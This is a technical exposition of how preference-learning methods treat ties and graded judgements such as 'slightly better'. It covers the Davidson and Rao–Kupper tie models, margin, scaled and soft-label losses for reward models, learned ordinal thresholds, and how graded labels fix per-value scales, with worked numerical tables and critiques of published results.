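The Davidson model of 1970 has no threshold. It keeps the Bradley–Terry rule that wins and losses occur in the ratio $\pi$ to $\pi'$. It then makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the other two chances, with a parameter $\nu$ for how common ties are. The three chances are therefore proportional to $\pi$, $\pi'$ and $\nu\sqrt{\pi\pi'}$, and dividing by their sum gives

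$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + \pi' + \nu\sqrt{\pi\pi'}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\pi\pi'}}{\pi + \pi' + \nu\sqrt{\pi\pi'}}$$

When $\kappa = 2$ and $\nu = 1$, both models give two entities of equal strength a one-third probability each of winning and a one-third probability of a tie. The Rao–Kupper model calculates these as 1/(1 + 2) for each win and 3/(3 × 3) for the tie, while the Davidson model calculates all three as 1/(1 + 1 + 1). With strengths of 4 and 1, the stronger entity's probability of winning is 4/6 under the Rao–Kupper model and 4/7 under the Davidson model, and the weaker entity's is 1/9 and 1/7.

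| Strengths | Model | Stronger entity | Tie | Weaker entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Rao–Kupper | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 and 1 | Davidson | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 4 and 1 | Rao–Kupper | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.111 |
| 4 and 1 | Davidson | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| 100 and 1 | Rao–Kupper | 0.980 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 100 and 1 | Davidson | 0.901 | 0.090 | 0.009 |

As the gap between two options grows, the chance of a tie falls more slowly in the Davidson model, so it may suit people who sometimes report a tie between clearly unequal options, for example because they think a lottery is fairer. But in both models the chance of a tie depends only on the gap and one parameter, so neither can represent someone who flips a coin more often when both patients have a strong claim.

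Both models also make a tie most likely when the scores are equal, so a tie still pulls the scores together. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), which builds both models into DPO, points out that the training objective for a tied pair favours the smallest possible gap. The strength of the pull depends on the threshold. With $\kappa$ at 100, the Rao–Kupper chance of a tie falls from 98% when the scores are equal to 93% at a gap of 2, so the loss rises by only 0.05. With a label of 0.5, the same increase in the gap raises the loss by 0.43.

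Recent work on ranking language models uses several of these treatments side by side. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) fits the Bradley–Terry model, counting each tie as half a win for each language model, and also fits the Davidson model. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) includes both tie models in a method that starts from right and wrong answers. Two language models tie when both solve a problem or both fail it, and the formulas treat these cases alike.

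### How the treatment changes the gap

Suppose two entities have strengths of 4 and 1, so the true gap is log 4, or 1.39. Many judges compare them and answer in exactly the proportions given above. The next table shows the gap a researcher would infer. In the last two rows, the researcher also estimates the tie parameter.

| Treatment of ties | If judges follow Rao–Kupper | If judges follow Davidson |
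|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 1.79 | 1.39 |
| Code them as 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.92 |
| Fit the Rao–Kupper model | 1.39 | 1.04 |
| Fit the Davidson model | 1.79 | 1.39 |

Coding ties as 0.5 makes the gap too small under both the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, because it adds the same amount to each entity's score. Discarding ties makes the gap too large if the judges follow the Rao–Kupper model, since the remaining answers favour the stronger entity by 6 to 1. Discarding them does not distort the gap if the judges follow the Davidson model, which keeps wins and losses at 4 to 1 by design.

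Giving ties their own probability is not always better than discarding them, because the wrong tie model can mislead just as much. A researcher cannot tell from a single pair which model is right, because either one can fit any split of wins, ties and losses if the gap in value and the tie parameter are both free. The researcher needs pairs with different gaps to see how quickly ties become rarer as the gap grows.

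These errors matter for value learning when some values produce more ties than others. If passengers often call two trips equally comfortable but rarely call them equally fast, coding ties as 0.5 shrinks the estimated gaps in comfort more than those in efficiency. An algorithm that later estimates priorities from people's choices would compensate for the smaller gaps by giving comfort too much weight.

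### When annotators have no tie option

Many data sets contain no ties because the annotators had to choose. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out how this affects the scores if people really follow the Rao–Kupper model. They assumed that annotators who would have reported a tie pick an answer at random. On average, a random pick has the same effect on the loss as a label of 0.5, so the Bradley–Terry model again infers gaps that are too small. If $d$ is the true gap, the inferred gap is

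$$\hat d = d + \log\left(\frac{2\kappa + (1 + \kappa^2)e^{-d}}{1 + \kappa^2 + 2\kappa e^{-d}}\right)$$

The added term always has the opposite sign to $d$. In the example with strengths of 4 and 1, it equals log 0.875, or −0.13, which reduces 1.39 to the 1.25 in the table. The term shrinks small gaps by a fixed proportion, but it shrinks large gaps by at most a fixed amount, because its size never exceeds $\log\big((1 + \kappa^2)/2\kappa\big)$.

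| $\kappa$ | Ties between equal entities | Reduction of very small gaps | Largest possible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 11% | 0.22 |
| 5 | 67% | 44% | 0.96 |
| 10 | 82% | 67% | 1.62 |

The bias depends entirely on the assumption that judges break ties at random. In the derivation of the Rao–Kupper model, a judge who reports a tie usually still perceives a slight difference. If she follows that perception when forced to choose, her answers obey the Bradley–Terry model exactly and there is no bias. In the example, she would pick the stronger entity in 60% of the ties. The kidney pilot study suggests that many people lean one way when they cannot flip a coin. For such people, a correction based on random picks could make the estimates worse.

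The paper's experiments used small, old models. In a simulation with known rewards, training with the Rao–Kupper model instead of Bradley–Terry reduced the average error in the reward gaps by 0.02 to 0.04. The researchers then built a correction for the bias into DPO and trained a small language model, Pythia-160M, on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons without ties. Accuracy on unseen comparisons rose from 53.3% to 60.4% with $\kappa$ at 5, where guessing would give 50%. Excluding cases the judge called a tie, a larger Pythia model trained with the correction beat one trained with ordinary DPO in 55.8% of cases when Llama 3 was the judge and 53.7% when Qwen 2 was.

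The gains probably did not come from a better account of ties. As printed, the algorithm's correction enlarges the model's gap before comparing it with the forced choices, when it should shrink it. In the example above, this would move the inferred gap from 1.25 to 1.13, further from the true 1.39. The code may differ from the printed steps, but the best value of $\kappa$ is also hard to explain. When the researchers used Llama and Qwen to identify pairs of equally good responses in HH-RLHF, Llama labelled 847 of the more than 160,000 pairs as equal (about 0.5%) and Qwen labelled 3,553 (about 2%). With $\kappa$ at 5, the Rao–Kupper model predicts ties in 67% of equal pairs and in 20% of pairs with a gap of 2.94. An earlier study had estimated that most gaps in this data set were no larger than 2.94.

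Liu, Ge and Zhu also trained on the ties that the two judges had labelled. The tie-aware method beat ordinary DPO more often as the share of tied pairs grew, and clearly beat it when every pair was a tie. They say their main limitation is the lack of ties labelled by people. Chatbot Arena has such ties, so a test with them should be possible.

### Scoring a tie

After training, a researcher compares each stored label with the model's prediction, $p$. In their 2025 paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues count the two as agreeing if both are above 0.5, both are below 0.5, or both are exactly 0.5. A neural network almost never gives two different trips exactly the same score, so nearly every tie counts as an error. If 20% of the labels are ties, even an excellent model cannot score much above 80%. The researchers report 100% agreement on comfort, but it could hardly have exceeded 72% if they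 had stored the unclear comfort pairs in the train data as ties.

Their 2026 paper on societies uses a different formula. For a stored pair, it tests whether the statement "the second entity ranks at least as high as the first" has the same truth value for the agent and for the model:

$$\mathbb{1}\big((e \preccurlyeq^{\text{agent}} e') \not\equiv (e \preccurlyeq^{\text{model}} e')\big)$$

The result is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise. The statement is true in either order for an agent who reports a tie, but in only one order for a model with unequal scores. Whether a tie counts as a disagreement therefore depends on the order in which the researcher wrote down the pair. The paper's verbal explanation avoids this problem by counting a disagreement whenever the two preferences differ.

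Suppose a driver calls the city route and the highway equally comfortable, and the model scores the city route −1.52 and the highway −1.50. If the highway comes first in the pair, $p$ is 0.505.

| Rule | City route stored first | Highway stored first |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper | Disagreement | Disagreement |
| 2026 paper, formula | Agreement | Disagreement |
| 2026 paper, explanation in words | Disagreement | Disagreement |
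| Tolerance band of 0.04 | Agreement | Agreement |

If the pairs are in random order, the formula counts about half of the ties as agreements. With 20% ties, the highest realistic score would then be about 90% instead of 80%. Two studies could therefore report different scores for the same model and answers.

### Tolerance bands

A *tolerance band* avoids these problems by treating any gap below a chosen size as a tie. In their 2026 paper on single agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a band of 0.04, which corresponds to labels between 0.49 and 0.51. They compared the true and learned scores on 1,000 random pairs of trajectories, using various weights to combine the values. The two scores produced the same result for at least 98.7% of pairs, on average, in the firefighter simulation and for all pairs in the Shanghai simulation. The band affected fewer than 7% of comparisons, so it could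 have changed these figures by at most seven percentage points.

In that test, the band applies to both the true and the learned scores, so widening it can turn a correct verdict into an error and back again. Suppose the true gap is 0.05 and the learned gap is 0.03. Without a band, both gaps have the same trajectory ahead, and the verdict is correct. With a band of 0.04, only the learned gap counts as a tie, so the verdict is an error. With a band of 0.06, both gaps count as ties and the verdict is correct again. A band wide enough to cover every gap would give any model 100% accuracy, so the share of comparisons affected by the band is worth reporting.

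When people supply the answers, the band applies only to the model's scores, and a very wide band no longer helps. The next table illustrates this with 100 invented answers, 20 ties and 80 preferences.

| Width of the band | Ties matched | Preferences matched | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No band | 0 | 72 | 72% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 71 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 14 | 65 | 79% |
| 1 | 19 | 40 | 59% |
| Covers every gap | 20 | 0 | 20% |

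Widening the band matches more ties but turns some correct preferences into errors. The best width depends on how many ties people report and on the scale of the scores. A band of 0.04 is 2.4 minutes if scores are in hours, but only 2.4 seconds if they are in minutes. Training on plain labels also tends to widen the gaps between scores, so a fixed band may cover fewer pairs the longer training lasts. To avoid picking a width that happens to inflate a model's accuracy, a researcher could use one part of the data to find the width at which the model predicts as many ties as people reported, then measure accuracy on the rest.

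A fitted tie model determines the width of the tie band, because it gives the range of gaps for which a tie is the most likely answer. In the Rao–Kupper model, a tie is most likely when the gap is smaller than $\log\big((\kappa^2 - 2)/\kappa\big)$, which is 1.53 for a $\kappa$ of 5 but zero for a $\kappa$ of 2. With a width of zero, a model that correctly gives equal pairs a one-in-three chance of a tie would almost never predict one, and would get every tie wrong. Scoring the probability that the model gave to each actual answer, as McElfresh and colleagues did with their coin flips, gives it credit for those tie probabilities and needs no band.

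## Learning from ordered grades such as "slightly better"

A tie is the middle of a longer scale, with grades such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" on either side. Many language model developers collect such grades when they train a *reward model*, a learned function that scores a language model's answers. The scores usually measure overall quality rather than one named value. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly.

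Most developers discard the grades and keep only which answer won, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Others drop the comparisons with weaker grades. For Llama 3, Meta merged its top two grades and discarded comparisons with lower ones, as Liu and colleagues note in their paper on ordinal feedback. Dropping weak grades can remove most of the data, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where only 291 of 821 judgements remained.

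### Three changes to the plain loss

The first methods for using grades changed the Bradley–Terry loss by hand. Let $d$ be the preferred answer's score minus the other's, and let $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$. The plain loss is $-\log \sigma(d)$, and the three variants are

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(d - m), \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(d)$$

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\,p \log \sigma(d) - (1 - p) \log \sigma(-d)$$

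*Llama 2* (2023) introduced the margin loss. One version sets $m$ to 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better or unsure". *HelpSteer2-Preference* introduced the scaled loss, which uses weights of 3, 2 and 1, so each "much better" pair counts as if it appeared three times in the data. Soft labels replace the grade with a number such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 or 0.65, so the loss is the same cross-entropy as for any other graded label.

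The table shows each loss applied to a pair graded "significantly better". The last column is for a case where 80% of judges call the first answer significantly better and 20% call the second significantly better.

| Loss | Value when $d$ = 1 | Best gap if all judges agree | Best gap with an 80–20 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.313 | No limit | 1.39 |
| Margin of 3 | 2.127 | No limit | 4.10 |
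| Scaled by 3 | 0.940 | No limit | 1.39 |
| Soft label of 0.95 | 0.363 | 2.94 | 1.21 |

With a margin of 3, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows past 3, from 0.693 at a gap of 3 to 0.049 at a gap of 6, so the margin is not a target. The scaled loss has no target gap either. It gives pairs with strong grades more weight in training, so the grade affects the gap between their scores only indirectly. Of the three methods, only soft labels link each grade to a definite gap, though that gap depends on the number the programmer picked.

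### How much the changes helped

Meta tested the margins on comparisons of helpfulness. The table gives the percentage of unseen pairs in which the reward model scored the preferred answer higher.

| Margins, from the top grade down | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
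| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The gain was half a percentage point at best, even though Meta had collected over a million comparisons. The larger margins also split the scores into two groups at the extremes, which could disturb later training. According to the same textbook, Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because the improvement shrank as the models grew. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), a margin likewise helped only slightly on ambiguous pairs, and soft labels did not help the model tell similar answers apart.

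The scaled loss did better in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. On RewardBench, a collection of pairs with a known better answer, the plain and margin losses both reached 91.5% and the scaled loss 92.7%. Starting from a model already trained on ratings raised these scores to 92.7%, 93.0% and 93.7% respectively. The researchers also applied the three losses directly to a language model, without a separate reward model. The win rates on Arena-Hard were 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9%. The uncertainty was almost three points either way, so the grades made no detectable difference on that test.

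### Ordered thresholds

None of these losses comes with an account of how a person arrives at a grade. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues provide one in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, using a standard statistical model for ordered categories. As in the Rao–Kupper model, a judge perceives the gap $d$ plus logistic noise, but now several thresholds divide the number line into intervals, one for each grade. The chance that the perceived gap falls below a threshold $\zeta$ is $\sigma(\zeta - d)$, so the chance of a grade between thresholds $a$ and $b$ is

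$$P(\text{grade}) = \sigma(b - d) - \sigma(a - d)$$

Suppose there are five grades, with thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and the first entity leads by 1. The chance of "slightly better" is σ(1) − σ(−0.5), or about 0.354. The last two columns give the loss for each possible answer.

| Grade | Perceived gap | Probability | Likelihood loss | All-threshold loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | above 2 | 0.269 | 1.31 | 2.04 |
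| Slightly better | 0.5 to 2 | 0.354 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Tie | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.195 | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| Slightly worse | −2 to −0.5 | 0.135 | 2.00 | 3.04 |
| Much worse | below −2 | 0.047 | 3.05 | 6.04 |

The *likelihood loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability of the grade the person gave. The *all-threshold loss* instead checks every threshold separately. If a judge says "slightly better", the gap should be above −2, −0.5 and 0.5 but below 2, and each of these four conditions adds a plain Bradley–Terry loss. An answer several grades away violates several conditions, which is why "much worse" is so costly. (The formula in the paper contains a slip that places each positive grade one interval too low, so that "slightly better" has the same loss as a tie. The figures here follow the intervals in the table.)

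With three grades, the thresholds are $-\eta$ and $\eta$, and the chance of "better" is $1 - \sigma(\eta - d) = 1/(1 + e^{-(d - \eta)})$, which is the Rao–Kupper formula.

Liu and colleagues objected to extending the Rao–Kupper model to finer grades because a developer would have to tune several thresholds by hand. Afsharrad's team avoids this by learning the thresholds together with the scores. However, training can then lower the loss just by scaling up the scores and thresholds together. In the example, the chance of "slightly better" is 0.354. Doubling the gap and all the thresholds raises it to 0.612, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 0.993, although the order and relative spacing stay the same. The team proves that if every gap in the data lies in the right interval, this scaling always lowers the loss, so no finite solution minimizes it.

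Their remedy is to add a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared thresholds. The thresholds kept growing throughout training without the penalty but settled with it, and the scores then settle too because the two are linked. The size of the scores therefore depends partly on the strength of the penalty, which a programmer chooses.

The thresholds for "slightly better" and "slightly worse" can be set equally far from zero or allowed to differ. Equal distances are correct if swapping the two answers simply reverses the grades, but people may not grade this way. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of the comparisons and the first in 36.5%, perhaps because they remembered the later answer better. Separate thresholds for each side could account for such a tendency.

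### Results with learned thresholds

Afsharrad's team trained reward models from three small language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B) on the human grades in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They tested all six combinations of model and dataset on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a similar collection with subtler differences. The percentages below are averages of their published scores over the six combinations.

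| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Scaled | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Soft label | 73.8 | 59.9 |
| Likelihood, symmetric thresholds | 78.5 | 63.8 |
| Likelihood, separate thresholds | 75.1 | 60.1 |
| All-threshold | 75.3 | 60.7 |

The symmetric version had the highest average on both benchmarks and came first in 7 of the 12 individual comparisons. But the other two threshold methods did no better than the old margin loss, so learning the thresholds is not enough by itself. The large gap between symmetric and separate thresholds is odd, because separate thresholds add just three parameters to a model with billions. Some of the gap may be chance, since the researchers used a single random seed.

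This comparison does not include the plain loss, so it cannot show whether using grades is better than ignoring them. A separate test, with Llama trained on HelpSteer2, did compare the two. The plain model ranked 433 RewardBench pairs wrongly and the symmetric threshold model 282, which is the paper's best evidence that grades help.

They also report that the average size of these errors, measured as the wrong answer's lead in score, fell by 87%, from 3.83 to 0.50. That figure is hard to interpret because plain training tends to widen all score gaps, while the penalty on the thresholds keeps them small. A model trained with the penalty would therefore have smaller leads even if its errors were equally serious. Dividing each error by the model's typical gap would make the comparison fairer.

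The earlier figure of about 85% of grades predicted within one grade comes from Llama on HelpSteer3, where the threshold model predicted about 55% exactly. On the HelpSteer2 test set, 72.5% of its predictions were within one grade and 29.7% were exact. Even always guessing the middle grade would be within one grade about 55% of the time on HelpSteer2 as a whole, because about 22% of pairs have the middle grade and 33% have a slight preference.

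The researchers also froze models trained with the older losses and fitted thresholds afterwards, to test whether the thresholds had to be learned jointly with the scores. On new data, these models were within one grade only 37–49% of the time, which is probably worse than always guessing the middle grade. The frozen margin model was within one grade 78% of the time on its training data and 49% on new data. Its thresholds had been fitted to pairs the model had already learned, and the score gaps were apparently different on new pairs. Fitting the thresholds on held-out pairs would have tested the older losses better.

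The middle grade in HelpSteer2 is also unusual, because annotators could not call two answers equally good. The organisers wanted to discourage noncommittal grades. The stored grade is the rounded average of three people's grades, so it is zero when, for example, two slightly prefer one answer and the third slightly prefers the other. The model's "tie" interval therefore mostly represents disagreement among annotators rather than indifference.

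### Grades as estimates of a population's view

Liu and colleagues use soft labels, which they justify by assuming that the average label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first answer. They call this the wisdom of the crowd, after Francis Galton's report of a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average of 787 guesses was off by one pound. For example, if 80% of people prefer the first answer, 80% of annotators could choose it and 20% could choose the second. If ties are allowed, 60% could choose the first answer and 40% a tie. With a tie counted as 0.5, the average label is 0.8 in both cases.

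Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the two patterns have the same expected loss and would lead to the same model with unlimited data. Finer labels are less noisy, which matters when data is limited. In this example, the variance of a single label is 0.16 with two options, 0.06 with three, and as low as 0.01 with five evenly spaced options. The paper's main theorem is a related result about *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise and so limits how badly they can overfit. Under the assumption, this complexity is never higher with graded labels than with two options. The theorem only bounds overfitting, so it doesn't guarantee higher accuracy in any given experiment.

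The assumption conflicts with the threshold model. In the earlier example with a gap of 1, coding the five grades as 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 gives an average label of 0.665, although 73.1% of judges would pick the first entity if forced to choose. A soft-label method would therefore infer a gap of 0.69 instead of 1. Liu and colleagues could reply that annotators should receive better instructions, such as their proposed definition of "slightly better" as a 75% share. No experiment in the paper tests whether people can follow such instructions.

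The experiments use simulated grades. A reward model with 27 billion parameters provided the "true" share for each pair, and the researchers drew labels that satisfied their assumption exactly. They then trained two small models five times each. The table gives the average accuracy on RewardBench, whose pairs differ from the training data.

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
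|---|---|---|
| Two options | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three options | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five options | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a tie option, and further grades added little. On pairs similar to the training data, all the methods scored within about half a percentage point of each other. Another experiment fixed the number of training pairs and varied the proportion of ties. Accuracy on similar pairs was slightly higher with 25–75% ties than with none, but results on RewardBench were mixed. Training only on ties failed because a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every answer the same score.

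In principle, many ungraded votes should also reveal how divided people are. *Diverging Preferences* found that reward models did not learn this in practice. The gap between the two scores in a pair was about as large when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even when training included every annotator's vote. Finer labels might help, but the simulated experiments cannot establish that real ones do.

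### Ordered ratings inside the model

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) applies the ordered scale to each answer instead of to the comparison. The reward model gives each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. It treats the two answers' ratings as independent and calculates the chance that the first answer wins as the chance that its rating is higher. If the first answer is equally likely to get 7 or 8, and the second 6 or 7, the first has the higher rating in three of the four combinations, so its chance of winning is 0.75. A spread-out distribution can also represent uncertainty about an answer's quality, which a single score cannot.

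People do not have to supply the ratings, because training can use plain comparisons. The researchers also label individual answers "good", "normal" or "bad", which steers the ratings of those answers towards 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3. These labels tie the ratings to an absolute scale, which comparisons alone cannot do.

In a test on role-playing conversations, the plain Bradley–Terry model scored 63.5 overall, a margin version 64.2 and the new model 64.3. Adding the quality labels raised the new model's score to 65.4. After training on a mixture of role-play and general data, the scores were 66.3, 67.9, 68.1 and 70.2, in the same order. The ordered ratings barely improved on a margin, and most of the gain came from the extra labels. Those labels had mixed effects on general benchmarks, which the researchers attribute to errors by the AI system that produced most of them. Using such labels for a value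 such as comfort would require people to say whether a trip is comfortable, as well as which of two trips is more comfortable.

### One set of thresholds for everyone

Afsharrad's team uses the threshold model with a single set of thresholds for all annotators. Suppose Ana calls a trip "much better" when she perceives a gap above 1, while Ben requires a gap above 3. For pairs with a true gap of 1, Ana will say "much better" half the time and Ben 12% of the time. From these answers alone, a model with a shared threshold of 2 would infer a gap of 2 for Ana's pairs and 0 for Ben's. If they judge different pairs, their different uses of "much better" will appear in the model as a difference between the trips.

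People do seem to differ this much. Among the experts who compared Chinese paintings for Zhao and colleagues, the share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7%. In the Rao–Kupper model, these shares correspond to thresholds of zero and at least 0.53. Experts who reported more ties agreed less with the group's ranking.

Afsharrad's team came closest to testing shared thresholds when they corrupted the training labels. Even when they moved every grade up or down by one step, accuracy on RewardBench was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. They conclude that learned thresholds absorb systematic errors by annotators. The experiment does not support this, because they chose the direction of each shift at random, whereas a strict annotator like Ben would shift every grade towards the middle. A one-step shift also never reverses a preference, since "slightly better" can only become a tie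 or "better". The model therefore still had good information about which answer won, which is all that RewardBench measures. By contrast, replacing half the labels with random grades reduced accuracy to 75.7%.

Thresholds may also differ between values. *Llama 2* gives some indirect evidence, because Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. When annotators graded one answer "significantly better", the safety model's choice matched theirs in 94.3% of safety comparisons, and the helpfulness model's choice matched theirs in 80.7% of helpfulness comparisons. For "negligibly better or unsure", the figures were almost the same, at 55.3% and 54.7%. If all the disagreement came from noise in people's answers, the top grade would correspond to a gap of about 2.8 on safety and 1.4 on helpfulness. But unsafe answers may be easier for a model to detect than unhelpful ones, in which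 case the annotators may have used the grades in the same way for both values.

Encouragingly, the grades in the same data apparently kept some of their meaning as the answers became more alike. As Meta's language models improved, annotators chose "negligibly better or unsure" more often and "significantly better" less often. If they had judged each pair only relative to the answers they were used to seeing, the mix of grades should have stayed roughly constant.

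A proper test would fit one model with shared thresholds and another with separate thresholds for each annotator and value, then compare their predictions on unseen grades. The averaged labels in HelpSteer2 are unsuitable because each combines several people's judgments. Separate thresholds would add few parameters. With five grades and symmetric thresholds, 50 commuters judging three values would need 300 thresholds, but each commuter would have to grade enough pairs on each value to estimate two thresholds.

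## Recovering a scale for each value

A grade such as "much better" helps place two trips on a scale of comfort. The two-route example showed that combining comfort with other values requires the sizes of the gaps between trips as well as their order. Two groundings can therefore match everything an agent says about each value, while only one fits the agent's overall choices.

### When the order is not enough

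Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove this in their 2025 paper with a small example. An agent ranks three entities on two values and overall.

| Question | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value 1 | A | C | B |
| Value 2 | B | C | A |
| Overall | A | B | C |

Both of the following groundings match the agent's rankings on the two values. They differ only in C's score on value 2.

| Entity | Value 1 (both groundings) | Value 2, first grounding | Value 2, second grounding |
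|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

With the first grounding, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give totals of 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.3 for C, which matches the agent's overall ranking. With the second, no weights produce this ranking. Putting A above B requires $w_1 > w_2$, but putting B above C requires $w_2 > 0.3w_1 + 0.7w_2$, or $w_2 > w_1$. These requirements conflict because C's scores in the second grounding are a mixture of 30% of A's and 70% of B's, so C's total always lies between theirs and can never come last.

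More generally, if C scores $a$ on value 1 and $b$ on value 2, some weights fit the overall ranking if and only if $a + b < 1$. The agent's rankings on the two values show only that $a$ and $b$ each lie between 0 and 1.

Graded labels would distinguish the two groundings. When the agent compares B with C on value 2, the gap is 0.7 in the first grounding and 0.3 in the second, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives labels of 0.668 and 0.574.

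The 2025 paper has only ungraded labels, so it instead fits the value scores and the weights together, which lets the overall choices influence the gaps between scores. On the Swiss train data, joint fitting reproduced 80.7% of the passengers' choices with a single value system. Fitting the value scores first and the weights afterwards reproduced 75.0%, even with more training. Both methods matched every value label.

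A drawback of the joint method is that people's choices help determine what comfort means. In one run without the mechanism that gives the value labels priority, the model reproduced 89.5% of the choices but only 64.2% of the labels for time efficiency, even though the rule for that value was simply that the faster trip is better. Graded labels on each value could determine how far apart the options are on that value without using the choices.

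### The algorithm step by step

In their 2026 paper on single agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn each value separately from graded labels on pairs of trajectories. A neural network scores single steps, such as driving along one road segment, and a trajectory's alignment is the sum of its steps' scores. The algorithm runs as follows for each value:

1. Set up a network that takes the features of a step, such as its fuel use, and returns a score.
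2. Draw a batch of labelled pairs from the data.
3. Add up the step scores of each trajectory in the batch.
4. Convert the difference between the two totals in each pair into a predicted label $p$, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
5. Adjust the network slightly to reduce the cross-entropy loss between $p$ and the agent's label $y$.
6. Return to step 2 until the planned amount of training is complete.

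The adjustment in step 5 is proportional to $y - p$. Suppose the label for the highway over the city route on sustainability is 0.69, and the model starts with equal scores, so $p$ is 0.5. If the algorithm could change the two totals directly, with a step size of 1, it would raise the highway's score by 0.19 and lower the city route's by the same amount. The gap would grow from 0 to 0.38, then to 0.57 and 0.67, and would settle at the correct 0.8. In practice the algorithm changes the network's parameters, so each adjustment also affects other trajectories with similar steps. (The update printed in the paper is missing a minus sign and would make the fit worse if taken literally. The loss formula is correct.)

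Nobody labels the individual steps, so the network must infer from many overlapping trajectories which steps made one trajectory better than another. This assumes that a value adds up over steps. Fuel use adds up this way, but a passenger might judge a trip's comfort by its worst minute, which no sum of step scores can represent.

### What exact labels determine

The paper proves three propositions about this method. The first is that exact graded labels determine all the scores on a value up to one constant, as long as a chain of comparisons connects the trajectories. This assumes that the network can represent the true scores and that training reaches the lowest possible loss.

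The proof starts from the loss for a pair, which is lowest when $p$ equals $y$. Each label corresponds to exactly one gap, so the trained model has the correct gap for every labelled pair. If its score for one trajectory in a pair is 2 points too high, its score for the other must also be 2 points too high. The same applies to each pair along the chain, so every trajectory's score is 2 points too high.

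In the first grounding above, for example, the labels on value 2 are 0.668 for B over C and 0.574 for C over A, which correspond to score gaps of 0.7 and 0.3. If the algorithm happens to give A a score of 5, it must give C 5.3 and B 6.

The second proposition shows that such constants are harmless. Suppose each learned score equals the true score multiplied by a positive number $b$, plus a constant $K_v$ that may differ between values. The weighted total of an entity is then

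$$\sum_v w_v\big(b\,A_v(e) + K_v\big) = b\sum_v w_v A_v(e) + \sum_v w_v K_v$$

The last term is the same for every entity, and multiplying all the totals by a positive number does not change their order. Every set of weights therefore ranks the entities the same way with the learned scores as with the true ones. With exact labels, the first proposition guarantees this condition with $b = 1$.

### When each value has its own scale

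The number $b$ must be the same for every value. Suppose an algorithm learns the first grounding correctly except that it doubles every score on value 2, so B scores 2 and C scores 0.6. The agent's weights of 0.6 and 0.4 now give totals of 0.6 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.42 for C, which wrongly puts B first.

Changing the weights to 0.75 and 0.25 restores the correct ranking, with totals of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.375. In general, dividing each weight by its value's stretch factor cancels the error. An unknown scale is therefore a milder problem than unknown gaps, because with unknown gaps there may be no weights that give the correct ranking.

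| What the learned scores get right | Do the agent's true weights give the correct ranking? | Do any weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the order on each value | Not always | Not always |
| The relative sizes of gaps within each value | Not always | Yes |
| The relative sizes of gaps within and between values | Yes | Yes |

An algorithm that estimates the weights from an agent's choices will correct for this automatically. But the estimated weights make value 1 appear three times as important to the agent as value 2, when the true ratio is 1.5. If the agent states her weights directly, nothing corrects the error and the model will recommend the wrong option.

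The 2026 method has a common scale only because its labels use the same unit for every value, which people may not do.

### How few comparisons could be enough

The first proposition covers only trajectories that appear in the data. To score new ones, the model has to learn how the value depends on features. The third proposition shows that, in the best case, where the value is a weighted sum of $p$ features, exact labels on $p + 1$ well-chosen trajectories determine it completely.

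Suppose a passenger's comfort falls by some amount for each change of train and by another amount for each minute between trains. There are two features, so three trips are enough.

| Trip | Changes | Minutes between trains | True comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 30 | −0.6 |
| Y | 0 | 60 | −1.2 |
| Z | 2 | 10 | −1.4 |

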